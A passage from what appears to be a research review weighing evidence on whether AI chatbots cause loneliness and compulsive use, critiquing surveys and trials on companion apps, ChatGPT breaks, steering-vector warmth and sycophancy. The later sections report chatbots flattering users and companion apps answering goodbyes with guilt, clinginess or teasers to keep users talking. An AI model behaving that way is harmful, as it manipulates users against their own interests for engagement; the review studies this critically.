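These figures need some caution because the main model adjusts for depression, and the depression data appear inconsistent. The average depression score was almost the same at the second and third surveys (12.39 and 12.45), and so was the spread of scores. Yet Hu reports that the share of students above the screening cutoff rose from 55% to 73% between those surveys. The two sets of numbers are unlikely to both be right.

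Diel and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Dong, Xie and Gong, which covered 21 papers and found positive links between AI use and loneliness in both directions. It examined AI technologies in general, including how physical embodiment affects the result, so it is not a direct estimate for companion chatbots. A lasting trait could also produce links in both directions, as in the example of 200 people, and pooling studies does not remove a bias they share.

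### How long to wait between surveys

The three studies had gaps of eight weeks, four months and a year between surveys, and each gap is suited to detecting a different kind of effect. If a month of heavy use made someone lonelier by 0.4 standard deviations and the effect then halved every month, only 0.025 would be left after four months, too little for most studies to detect. But if chatbots harm people by slowly weakening their friendships, eight weeks may be too short to see it.

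Users can form a view of a new chatbot within weeks. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, asked 110 people who already had AI companions to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. From the third week, their perceptions of it began to converge on their perceptions of their own companions. Newcomers might take longer, since these people seem to have carried over expectations from their own companions. Still, surveys four months apart could miss the whole period in which a relationship forms.

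Long gaps also leave time for the product to change. Zhang and colleagues did not know when Character.AI changed its models or moderation rules during their study, so they could not check whether those changes affected users.

### People who quit

Of the 439 people who returned to the Character.AI study, 108 had stopped using chatbots. Zhang and colleagues kept them in the main analysis and counted their use as zero, which reduces the survivor bias described earlier. Without them, the link between later intensity and later well-being was stronger, at −0.12 instead of −0.08.

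If giving up the chatbot had restored people's well-being, including quitters should have made the link stronger, because they would combine zero use with high well-being. Including them weakened it instead, but the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in both figures, so this is only a weak hint that quitting did not help much. A more direct test would compare each quitter's well-being before and after stopping, though people often quit because something else in their lives has changed.

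Selection and compulsive use might also be easiest to see in who quits and who continues. The odds of continuing roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in intensity of use. Using chatbots for companionship made no detectable difference. But the researchers did not include well-being in this analysis, so it does not show whether unhappy people were more likely to stay. They also did not ask whether those who continued had tried to stop.

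### No measurements from before first use

To join the Character.AI study, people had to have used the app for more than a month, and half had used it for more than a year. Hu's students had all used an AI chat tool in the three months before the first survey. Chatbots may therefore have already affected the people in both studies before the baseline measurements.

A study that enrols people who already use a chatbot can miss its early effects. If a new user's well-being falls from 5 to 4 in her first month and then stays there, a study that enrols her in the second month will record 4 at both surveys and find no change. It can miss early benefits in the same way, so its results could make chatbots look better or worse than they are.

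Folk and Dunn's study is better suited to this question because most of its participants were not using chatbots socially at any given survey. If some began during the year, their earlier answers describe them before that period of use. Comparing these new users with equally lonely people who did not start would be more informative than comparing established users with one another. However, the surveys asked only about the past four months, so some apparent new users may have used a chatbot before the study.

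Old social media posts might help because they are dated, so researchers can look at what people wrote before they joined a forum about companion chatbots. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) describes a study of Reddit users over time, which compared people who posted in forums such as r/Replika with similar groups who did not use companion chatbots. But people choose when to join these forums, and many may have been talking to Replika for months before they first posted about it.

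## Trials that give people a chatbot or take it away

Surveys that follow the same people for months can't rule out that something else made them both chat more and feel lonelier. Random assignment addresses this by letting chance decide who uses a chatbot. If a computer splits 1,000 people at random, the two halves will have about the same number of lonely people, about the same number whose partner is about to leave them, and a similar mix of traits that nobody thought to measure. The bracketed term in the earlier formula for the gap between users and non-users, the gap that would have existed anyway, is therefore zero on average. Any difference between the groups comes from the chatbot or from chance, and chance matters less as the groups get larger.

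But chance only decides which group people join. Some people told to chat won't bother, and some people told to stop will carry on. Researchers usually handle this by reporting the intention-to-treat effect, which is the difference between the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not people complied:

E[Y | assigned to a chatbot] − E[Y | assigned to no chatbot]

Leaving out the people who disobeyed reintroduces selection bias. Suppose researchers ask 200 people to give up a chatbot that has no effect, and 100 of them are lonely. Half of the lonely people break the ban, as do 10 of the others. Of the 140 who obey, only 50 (36%) are lonely, compared with 50% in the control group, so the ban seems to have worked. Comparing everyone by assigned group, whether or not they obeyed, gives the correct result of 50% in both. But disobedience still dilutes a real effect, so if a fifth of people ignore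 the ban, the measured effect shrinks by about a fifth. Dropout is harder to deal with because the researchers don't have answers from the people who left.

### Relief that lasts less than a day

Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a short time. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) assigned people to spend 15 minutes talking to a companion chatbot, talking to a stranger online, using YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot, a drop of 0.25 standard deviations. The drop was almost the same with the stranger (0.24). YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier.

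The comparison with a stranger is weak. Only 46 people remained in that group, and assignment was not fully random because the researchers moved anyone who had no partner within a minute to a different group. The finding that talking to the companion reduced loneliness has stronger support. In a later experiment with 713 people, the researchers asked about loneliness only after the chat, in case asking beforehand had prompted people to report an improvement. People who had talked to the companion still scored 11 points lower on loneliness than people who had talked to a chatbot that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion.

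De Freitas and colleagues also ran a week-long trial in which one group chatted for 15 minutes a day and the other only answered daily questions about loneliness. Average loneliness in the chatbot group fell from 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it. The coefficients in the paper imply an average of about 36 in the control group. So when people returned for their next chat, they were about as lonely as those who had not chatted. De Freitas likewise writes in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the relief is acute and does not accumulate across sessions.

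Relief that wears off overnight gives people a reason to come back every day. That could contribute to compulsive use, but the trial did not measure whether anyone had trouble stopping. The main analysis left out the 23% of the chatbot group and 14% of the control group who did not finish all seven days, although the results were similar when the researchers included them.

Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), a summary of a seminar by De Freitas, adds that lonelier people benefited more. Some or all of that difference could arise without the chatbot, because people who score unusually high on a loneliness questionnaire tend to score lower the next time anyway. The fair comparison is with equally lonely people who did not chat.

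### Giving people a chatbot for weeks

In the word-game trial mentioned earlier, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults to use Replika or play three New York Times word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and checked that they did so using time-stamped screenshots. They found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or the effects people thought their daily task had on their relationships.

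This does not rule out a small effect. The researchers analysed only the 155 people who finished, rather than everyone assigned to a group. With fewer than 80 people in each group, they were likely to detect a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations or more. They also asked participants not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the relationship shallower than usual.

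One difference was that on days 7 and 14, the Replika users had a stronger desire for company and support than the game players (about 1.9 versus 1.5 on a five-point scale). By day 21 the gap was no longer significant. If Replika had satisfied people's need for company, their desire for it should have fallen. Perhaps the conversations made people want more company, or made them notice that they lacked it.

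The follow-up four weeks later is the closest these trials come to testing whether a companion is habit-forming. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, 14 had kept using Replika for at least a few days and 40 had kept playing the word games. Six were still using Replika at the follow-up, compared with 26 still playing. So most people who try a companion at researchers' request don't quickly get hooked. But companies don't recruit users this way. The six people still using Replika may be the ones who matter for this question, and nobody knows whether they had trouble controlling their use.

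Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether Replika affected vulnerable people differently. They used loneliness, self-esteem, mental health and similar measures to sort the chatbot group into 31 vulnerable people and 47 others, and found no significant difference in how much impact people thought Replika had on their social lives. This is a weak test because a vulnerable person whom Replika harmed could get the same score as one whom it helped. A proper test would check whether the difference between the Replika and word-game groups was larger among vulnerable people than among others.

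Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned 296 first-semester students to spend two weeks texting a random fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal, according to the university's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a fellow student and by about 2% among those who texted Sam or kept a journal. Students were in a less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but this did not lead to a greater drop in loneliness.

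The human partners had some advantages unrelated to texting. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that each pair had briefly met in person before texting. A fellow student can also invite someone to a study group, and a third of the pairs exchanged contact details at the end. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations.

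Whether Sam looks harmful depends on what it replaces. On these figures, a student loses nothing by talking to Sam instead of writing in a journal, but misses a reduction in loneliness of about seven percentage points if Sam replaces conversations with a classmate. The UBC researchers say that the trial does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. Their plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), describes the sample as representative of the French population. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, puts its size at 12,365, with half assigned to chat. People in the chatbot group enjoyed the conversations, but compared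 with the control group, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood. They also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

Osmonbekov gives no effect sizes, so the differences may be too small for most people to notice. A trial this large can detect differences of about 0.05 standard deviations. The control group also had no matching task, such as keeping a daily journal, which would have shown whether thinking about one's problems every day might lower mood even without a chatbot. Louis Fréget told Osmonbekov that some AI conversations may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out.

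A different kind of chatbot may have the opposite effect. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, assigned 486 students to use a well-being app called Flourish or no app. The app's chatbot suggests activities such as paying someone a compliment or having a meaningful conversation. The researchers found that loneliness fell slightly faster in the app group, even when they included students regardless of how much they used the app. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish, and a third holds shares in it.

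| Trial | What people did | Comparison | Length | Loneliness with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | Companion chatbot, 15 minutes a day | Daily questions only | 7 days | Lower just after each chat |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika, 10 minutes a day | Word games | 21 days | No significant difference |
| UBC | Supportive chatbot, daily messages | Journal, or a fellow student | 14 days | Same as the journal, higher than with the student |
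| Fréget and colleagues | A personal AI conversation a day | Life as usual | 28 days | Higher |
| Cachia and colleagues | Well-being app, at least twice a week | No app | 6 weeks | Slightly lower |

These results conflict less than they seem to. People often feel better right after a conversation, but that is weak evidence of how lonely they will be at the end of the month. Over several weeks, the effect seems to depend on what the chatbot encourages people to do and what they would otherwise have been doing.

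### Two weeks without AI

All these trials asked people to start something, whereas Zhao, Wang and colleagues asked regular users to stop using AI assistants in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (November 2026). Their trial included 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to do so for one day. They gave the control group a one-day break to make the trial's aims harder to guess, and in the hope that similar shares of both groups would stay in the trial.

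A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device. Participants could earn $80 for a full two-week break or $5.71 for a single day. They answered short daily questionnaires, five surveys during the trial, and a follow-up survey two weeks after the ban ended.

The table shows how the two-week group differed from the one-day group, in standard deviations.

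| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the ban | −0.10 | Yes (p = 0.028) |
| How often people met others in person | +0.18 | Yes (p = 0.019) |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes (p = 0.015) |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (p = 0.053) |
| Loneliness two weeks after the ban | −0.16 | Yes (p = 0.016) |
| Overall well-being two weeks after the ban | +0.07 | No (p = 0.320) |
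| Problematic AI use two weeks after the ban | −0.12 | No (p = 0.079) |

Neither emotional state nor overall well-being changed significantly during the ban. The abstract reports a significant increase in time spent socialising. In the daily questionnaires, the average difference was not significant (p = 0.077), but the gap between the groups widened as the ban went on. Working time didn't change significantly, so people did not find time for friends by working less.

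A difference of 0.10 standard deviations is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one from the group banned from using AI for two weeks would be less lonely about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the ban did nothing. The effect on people who kept to the ban may have been a little larger, because not everyone did. About 81% of those in the two-week group who finished the trial complied fully. If the ban did nothing for the others, its effect on those who complied was about 0.12 standard deviations.

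The effect on loneliness may not have grown after the ban. The estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.16, but the p-values imply plausible ranges of about 0.01 to 0.19 during the ban and 0.03 to 0.30 afterwards. It is also unclear why people stayed less lonely. At the follow-up, the two-week group said they were using AI much less than the control group did, but among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages or time. Perhaps people kept up the social contact they had resumed, or perhaps they described their lives differently after a break they had noticed and been paid for.

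Problematic use is the outcome closest to compulsive use. The best estimate is that the break reduced it slightly, but the data are consistent with anything from a reduction of a quarter of a standard deviation to no effect. The estimate is too uncertain to show whether the break helped people control their use.

### How secure the result is

Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers had planned the trial to detect differences of at least 0.30 standard deviations, three times what they found. When a trial is too small to detect an effect reliably, a statistically significant result tends to exaggerate the effect, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. The researchers also switched their main analysis from the planned comparison of the groups at the end of the ban to a model that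 uses every survey. This is a reasonable way to gain precision, and they report that a version of the planned analysis gave estimates of similar size and direction. But those estimates may not be statistically significant, because the planned analysis is less precise.

The control group also lost more people, with 74% finishing the trial compared with 86% of the two-week group, perhaps because the two-week group had more money at stake. If the control group had finished at the same rate, 274 of its members would have answered the last survey instead of 237. For dropout to explain the whole effect, the 37 missing people would need to have improved by about 0.7 standard deviations more than the people who stayed. That seems unlikely, but a smaller difference could explain part of the effect. The follow-up results are less reliable, because only 442 of the original 625 people answered that survey.

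Participants also knew whether they had given up AI for a day or for two weeks. Those who went two weeks without ChatGPT may have expected to feel more sociable and answered accordingly. But if they had expected the break to do them good, they would probably also have reported better moods and higher well-being, and they didn't. OpenAI helped pay the participants through a research grant but had no role in the design or analysis.

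The researchers found that people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer benefited more from the break, but the daily time people reported spending on AI made no difference. If time with AI makes people lonely, the heaviest users would be expected to benefit most, because they had the most time to regain. One explanation is that people estimate their use badly, as the comparison of self-reports and device records showed, which can hide a real pattern. Another is that AI slowly changes whom people turn to for help, so years of use matter more than minutes per day. But people were not randomly assigned to open accounts early. Early users may differ from later ones in their jobs, age or social lives, and one of those differences could explain why they benefited more.

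### Who took part

The trial provides little direct evidence about companion chatbots, because about 84% of participants used AI mostly for productivity, a fifth had never used it socially, and only 3.2% of participants' conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. A ban on Replika could have a larger effect, since a companion may replace friends more directly. It could also have the opposite effect if people lost their main source of comfort.

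The $40 weekly payment matters even more for questions about compulsive use, because everyone in the trial had agreed in advance to give up AI for that amount. A person who can't get through an evening without a chatbot might refuse $400. Others with the same problem might have joined because they wanted help to stop, but the researchers did not recruit people on that basis. The trial therefore probably included few of the people who find it hardest to stop.

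Zhao and colleagues borrowed their design, which compares a long break with a short one, from earlier trials that paid people to leave social media. They write that giving up social media can increase offline social activity and improve subjective well-being. Their own trial also found more social contact, but no improvement in well-being. Social media mainly takes time away from friends, whereas an AI assistant can also answer the questions people used to ask their friends.

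### Whether chatbots displace people

The trials give better evidence than the surveys of Character.AI users that AI use displaces time with other people. In France, people randomly assigned to chat with a chatbot spent less time with friends and family. In the United States, people randomly assigned to stop using AI met others in person more often. Getting both results would be surprising if AI use had no effect on social contact.

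In 7.7% of written answers in the American trial, people in the two-week group said they had turned to others for help or conversation that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes. A larger share (18.8%) said they had made more effort to talk to others. But 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, and 9% reported worse or mixed interactions. The researchers' analysis also suggests that spending more time with others, and being more satisfied with that time, accounted for part of the fall in loneliness. This evidence is weaker because the researchers randomly assigned people to give up AI, but not to see more of their friends. People who were becoming less lonely for other reasons may have gone out more.

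AI use now seems fairly likely to displace some human contact, at least for some people, which supports a causal explanation for part of the link between chatbots and loneliness. However, both trials relied on people's own reports of their social lives, and Guingrich and Graziano found no sign that Replika harmed relationships. The effect on loneliness in the American trial was small, and neither trial shows that displacement leads to compulsive use.

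### Why giving and removing need not mirror each other

If using a chatbot makes people lonelier, taking it away may not reverse the whole effect. Suppose a chatbot cheers people up slightly in the first month, but over three years they let friendships lapse and become lonelier by 0.3 standard deviations. A one-month trial with new users would find a small benefit. A two-week ban after three years might reduce loneliness by only 0.1, because only some old friends would reply to a message. Neither trial would detect the full 0.3 increase, even if both were run correctly.

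Taking a chatbot away can also make people feel worse at first. Smokers often become irritable and anxious when they quit, even if smoking has been bad for them. Similarly, a person who depends emotionally on a chatbot might feel lonelier during the first two weeks without it, even if the chatbot had isolated them. A short ban would then make a harmful product look helpful. The American trial would not show this effect, because few of its participants used AI for comfort.

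The comparison also differs because a new user goes back to a life that worked without a chatbot, while a long-term user may have built work, evenings and friendships around one. Dora Zhao told Dolan that her team chose a ban partly because many researchers had already studied what happens when people start using AI, and a ban was better suited to studying sustained use. Trials that give people a chatbot therefore address whether people should start using one, and trials that take it away address whether they should stop.

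### What healthy newcomers cannot show

Most participants in the trials that gave out chatbots were not vulnerable. Petrova notes that most of the UBC students were not severely lonely when they started. The longest of these trials lasted six weeks, whereas a diagnosis of gaming disorder normally requires the behavior to have lasted at least 12 months. In some of the trials, researchers asked participants to chat for only 10 or 15 minutes a day, while some companion users chat for hours. If compulsive use takes a year of heavy use to develop, none of these trials would have detected it.

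Harm to a few people would also be hard to detect in an average. If a chatbot made the most vulnerable 5% of participants lonelier by 0.5 standard deviations and did nothing to the rest, researchers would need about 50,000 people to have a good chance of detecting the average effect of 0.025 standard deviations. If they recruited only vulnerable people, about 130 would be enough. Elizabeth Dunn, the UBC study's senior author, raises the possibility that companions could be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults, but a trial of students with plenty of company can't test that either.

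Even if researchers recruit vulnerable people, they can't randomly assign them to three years of heavy use. They can ask vulnerable long-term users to stop for a while, but those who find it hardest to stop are also the most likely to refuse or to keep using the chatbot. Such people sometimes lose a chatbot involuntarily, when a company changes or withdraws it.

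## Trials that change how the chatbot behaves

Trials that give people a chatbot or take it away can't test engagement tuning, because they don't vary how the chatbot behaves. To test the tuning, researchers have to give everyone a chatbot and randomly assign each person either a version trained to prolong conversations or a plainer one. Any later difference between the two groups then comes from the design or from chance.

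Trials that compare two versions of a chatbot can measure compulsive use of it as an outcome, because everyone in them has a chatbot. Participants also don't have to know which version they have, whereas people who give up ChatGPT for two weeks know they have. But these trials can't show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. If both versions made one user in 20 compulsive, there would be no difference between the groups.

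### Text, voice and topic

In a four-week trial of ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned 981 participants to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one. They also randomly assigned participants to have personal conversations, non-personal ones or conversations about anything they liked. At the end of the trial, the researchers compared the groups on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

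The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that participants were less lonely on average after the trial, especially those who had used the expressive voice. But every group had a chatbot, so loneliness might have fallen without one. The October 2025 revision reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any outcome.

The assigned topics probably changed what people talked about. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same three kinds of conversation. Emotional support made up 43.1% of conversations in the personal group, 9.6% in the group that could choose any topic, and almost 0% in the non-personal group.

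With about 327 people using each mode, Fang and colleagues were likely to detect a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations between two modes, or a somewhat smaller one after adjusting for people's starting scores. So the trial makes large effects of voice or topic over four weeks unlikely. It provides little evidence about engagement tuning, because nobody had trained these versions to keep people talking.

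News reports focused on the link described earlier between spending more time with the chatbot and ending the trial worse off. The trial randomly assigned each person's mode and topic, but people decided for themselves how long to use the chatbot, and someone having a bad month may have used it more.

Participants also spent little time chatting, averaging 5.3 minutes a day when they had agreed to five. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. A few extra minutes a day seem unlikely to make someone noticeably lonelier within a month, and it is more plausible that lonely people chat a little longer. Because nobody averaged even half an hour a day, the trial can't show what several hours a day would do.

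### Setting the dose

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a feature that could hold people's attention. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, they varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At the low end it was formal and cold, while at the high end it joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user.

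They controlled this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through a series of layers. The researchers started with nearly 16,000 pairs of replies, in which one reply sought a relationship and the other avoided it. They used these to find a single list of numbers, v, with two properties. Adding v to the activations at one layer made the relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more likely. In the trial, the model then ran with

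new activations = old activations + λ·v

where λ is the dose. The researchers used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At zero, people talked to the ordinary version of Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that anyone can download. In a preliminary study of 297 people, the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and its replies stayed about as coherent.

A written instruction to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can persuade a model to ignore its instructions. A lonely participant assigned to a cold chatbot might ask it to act like a close friend, so the people most at risk could have ended up with a different kind of chatbot from the one they were assigned. When the researchers simulated such requests, models that relied on instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than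 0.25.

The vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, meaning it was more likely to tell users what they want to hear. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at a dose of 1.5, though the trial used a slightly narrower range of doses. Sycophancy may therefore have caused part of any effect that a higher dose had.

For the main trial, 2,028 British adults signed up to talk to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and about 90% finished. They were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional topics or British politics, and to use a chatbot that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later.

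### Less enjoyment and more sadness at parting

The table compares people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot (the two positive doses) with people who had a relationship-avoiding one (the two negative doses).

| Outcome | Difference | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 points out of 100 | Yes |
| How helpful it was | +0.22 points | No |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.04 points | Yes |
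| Feeling connected and understood | +10.34 points | Yes |
| Wanting to discuss problems with it and using its advice | +2.71 points | Yes |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.83 points | Yes |
| Emotional health | 0.00 standard deviations | No |
| Social health | +0.04 standard deviations | No |

These averages don't show how ratings changed over the month. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold one, but by the twentieth session the gap was only 4 points. By then, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking chatbot slightly less and had come to like the cold one more.

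Sadness at parting, which the researchers call separation distress, rose by contrast. The average increase was 1.9 points a week across the whole trial, and it was faster at higher doses. Their model implies that the gap between the two groups widened by a little under one point a week. In Robinson and Berridge's theory of addiction, this would be a case of wanting increasing while liking decreases.

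Most of the rise, however, came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot permanently. They could have been sad about losing it without having become more dependent on it each week. Measuring their sadness again in an ordinary fifth week would have shown whether it was still growing. The overall difference of 6.04 points between the groups is stronger evidence, because both groups faced the same ending.

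In the single-session group, a warm chatbot had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month after the conversation. The different result in the four-week trial could come from how often people talked to the chatbot or from how recently, because they answered that question right after their last conversation. People were also not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

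Enjoyment, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of warmth, around 0.5, and fell at the highest dose. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people are put off when a machine displays too much emotion. They also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that the typical 2025 model behaved like their chatbot at a dose of about 0.28. If so, making a typical chatbot somewhat warmer would increase both its appeal and people's attachment to it, and a company that tuned for enjoyment might unintentionally settle near the dose that produces the most attachment.

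The health results are precise enough to be informative. For emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general well-being, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so any average benefit or harm from warmth over the month must have been tiny. For social health, which combined loneliness and social ties, the interval is −0.02 to 0.10.

The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the chatbot's warmth. People who discussed their feelings and personal problems ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed politics. Compared with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who discussed personal topics had about the same emotional health, and those who discussed politics had slightly better. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal conversations more likely failed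 to help than did direct harm, though the comparison with people who talked only once was not randomised.

### One extra case in every 23 people

Averages could hide a few people who were becoming dependent, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each participant's enjoyment had risen or fallen over the month, and did the same for sadness at parting. This gave four profiles.

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
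|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Enjoyment fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The paper describes the 23.0% whose sadness rose while their enjoyment fell as showing signals of dependency formation. This figure doesn't show that nearly a quarter of people start to become dependent on a chatbot within a month.

The sorting uses only the direction of each change, so someone whose enjoyment falls from 70 to 69 while her sadness rises from 20 to 21 lands in the dependency profile. If nobody's feelings changed and only their answers varied from day to day, each measure would appear to rise for half the people and fall for the other half, and about 25% would land in each profile by chance.

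A fairer calculation accounts for how common each change was. Sadness rose for 68.2% of people and enjoyment fell for 41.1%. If the two changes were unrelated, 0.682 × 0.411, or 28%, of people would have both, which make up the dependency profile. The trial found 23%, so the two changes occurred together less often than expected by chance, and the 23% is not an estimate of how common dependence is.

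The comparison between randomised groups is more useful, because random variation should affect both equally. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking rather than a relationship-avoiding chatbot, one more will have the dependency profile. Their odds ratio of 1.28 implies rates of roughly 25% and 21%. The figure was also one in 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones. When they compared people who had both the relationship-seeking chatbot and emotional conversations with people who had neither, it was one in 11, or roughly 27% against 18%.

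The first estimate is weakly supported. The researchers tested only for an increase, and a conventional test for a change in either direction would give a p-value of about 0.05. The data are consistent with anything from almost no extra cases to one in about 12 people. The estimate of one in 11 is better supported, with a plausible range of roughly one in 7 to one in 30.

Even a real difference between the groups may not be a difference in dependence. The warm chatbot started out more engaging, so enjoyment of it had further to fall. If sadness rose for 68% of people in each group, and only six more people in every hundred got bored with the warm chatbot, that alone would produce about four extra dependency profiles per hundred people, or about one in 23. A better test would be whether people with this profile later had more trouble cutting down than other participants did.

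Kirk and colleagues call their figure a "number needed to harm", a term from medicine for how many people must take a drug before one more of them suffers a side effect, but nobody has yet shown that this profile is harmful. They also compared warm chatbots with distinctly cold ones. Most people would be switching between an ordinary chatbot and a slightly warmer one, so a realistic design change would probably have a smaller effect.

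### Flattery without the friendship

Another trial varied the chatbot's flattery but not the rest of its manner. For *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans either to have no chatbot or to discuss personal dilemmas with one that agreed with them, stayed neutral or challenged them. The three chatbots used the same OpenAI model and the same instructions on tone. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks.

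People who used the flattering chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social lives than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, or 0.20 standard deviations). They also came closer to preferring the chatbot to friends and family as a source of advice. The trials that gave people a chatbot or took it away suggested that AI displaces some time with others. In this trial, people spent as much time with others but valued it less, perhaps because friends seemed like hard work compared with a chatbot that always responded with understanding.

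The trial used dilemmas where flattery was likely to matter, such as whether to end a friendship or neglect sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday conversations. People felt better right after talking to the flattering chatbot than after the others, but flattery had no detectable effect on their emotional well-being over the three weeks.

This is also one of the few randomised trials to test whether a design affects some people more than others. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the flattering chatbot changed people's preference for AI advice more when they had weaker social networks. But with about 340 people per group, the trial could be expected to detect a difference in effect between well-connected and poorly connected people only if it was at least about 0.4 standard deviations. The average effect on that preference was 0.19. Even if the flattering chatbot had affected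 isolated people twice as much as others, the trial would probably not have detected the difference.

In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three chatbots, without labels, and 54.6% picked the flattering one as the one they would most like to keep talking to. They tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. A company that relied on such choices would make its chatbot more flattering. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people likewise favoured the warm chatbot more at first than they did a month later.

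### Companions that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps try to persuade users to stay when they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. An app can therefore often detect when an engaged user is about to leave.

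The researchers then tested how six apps respond to a goodbye, collecting 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
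| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average is 37.4% for the first five apps and 31% if Flourish, the well-being app, is included. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to be hurt, hinting at something interesting to come, and describing the character holding the user back.

These figures show how often apps produce such replies, but not why. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI host huge numbers of invented characters, and the researchers picked popular ones at random, so a jealous boyfriend who grabs the user's arm may be behaving as his writer intended. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its owner has published its methods for tuning chatbots to increase engagement. A company could still forbid its characters to reply this way, and Flourish shows that a companion can do without such replies.

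To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie. Each participant then said goodbye and received a randomly assigned reply from Jessie. After that, participants could leave immediately or stay for up to 10 more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A friendly goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
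| Claimed to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Said the user was leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Demanded an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbed the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Had "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Every tactic produced more engagement than the friendly goodbye. The paper's headline figure is an increase of up to 14 times, but that ratio is large because hardly anyone wrote again after a friendly goodbye. In absolute terms, the most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three messages.

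The extra messages were associated with participants' reports of curiosity or anger, not enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied out of politeness. One wrote "Sorry that's a little creepy". An app would record all of these messages as engagement.

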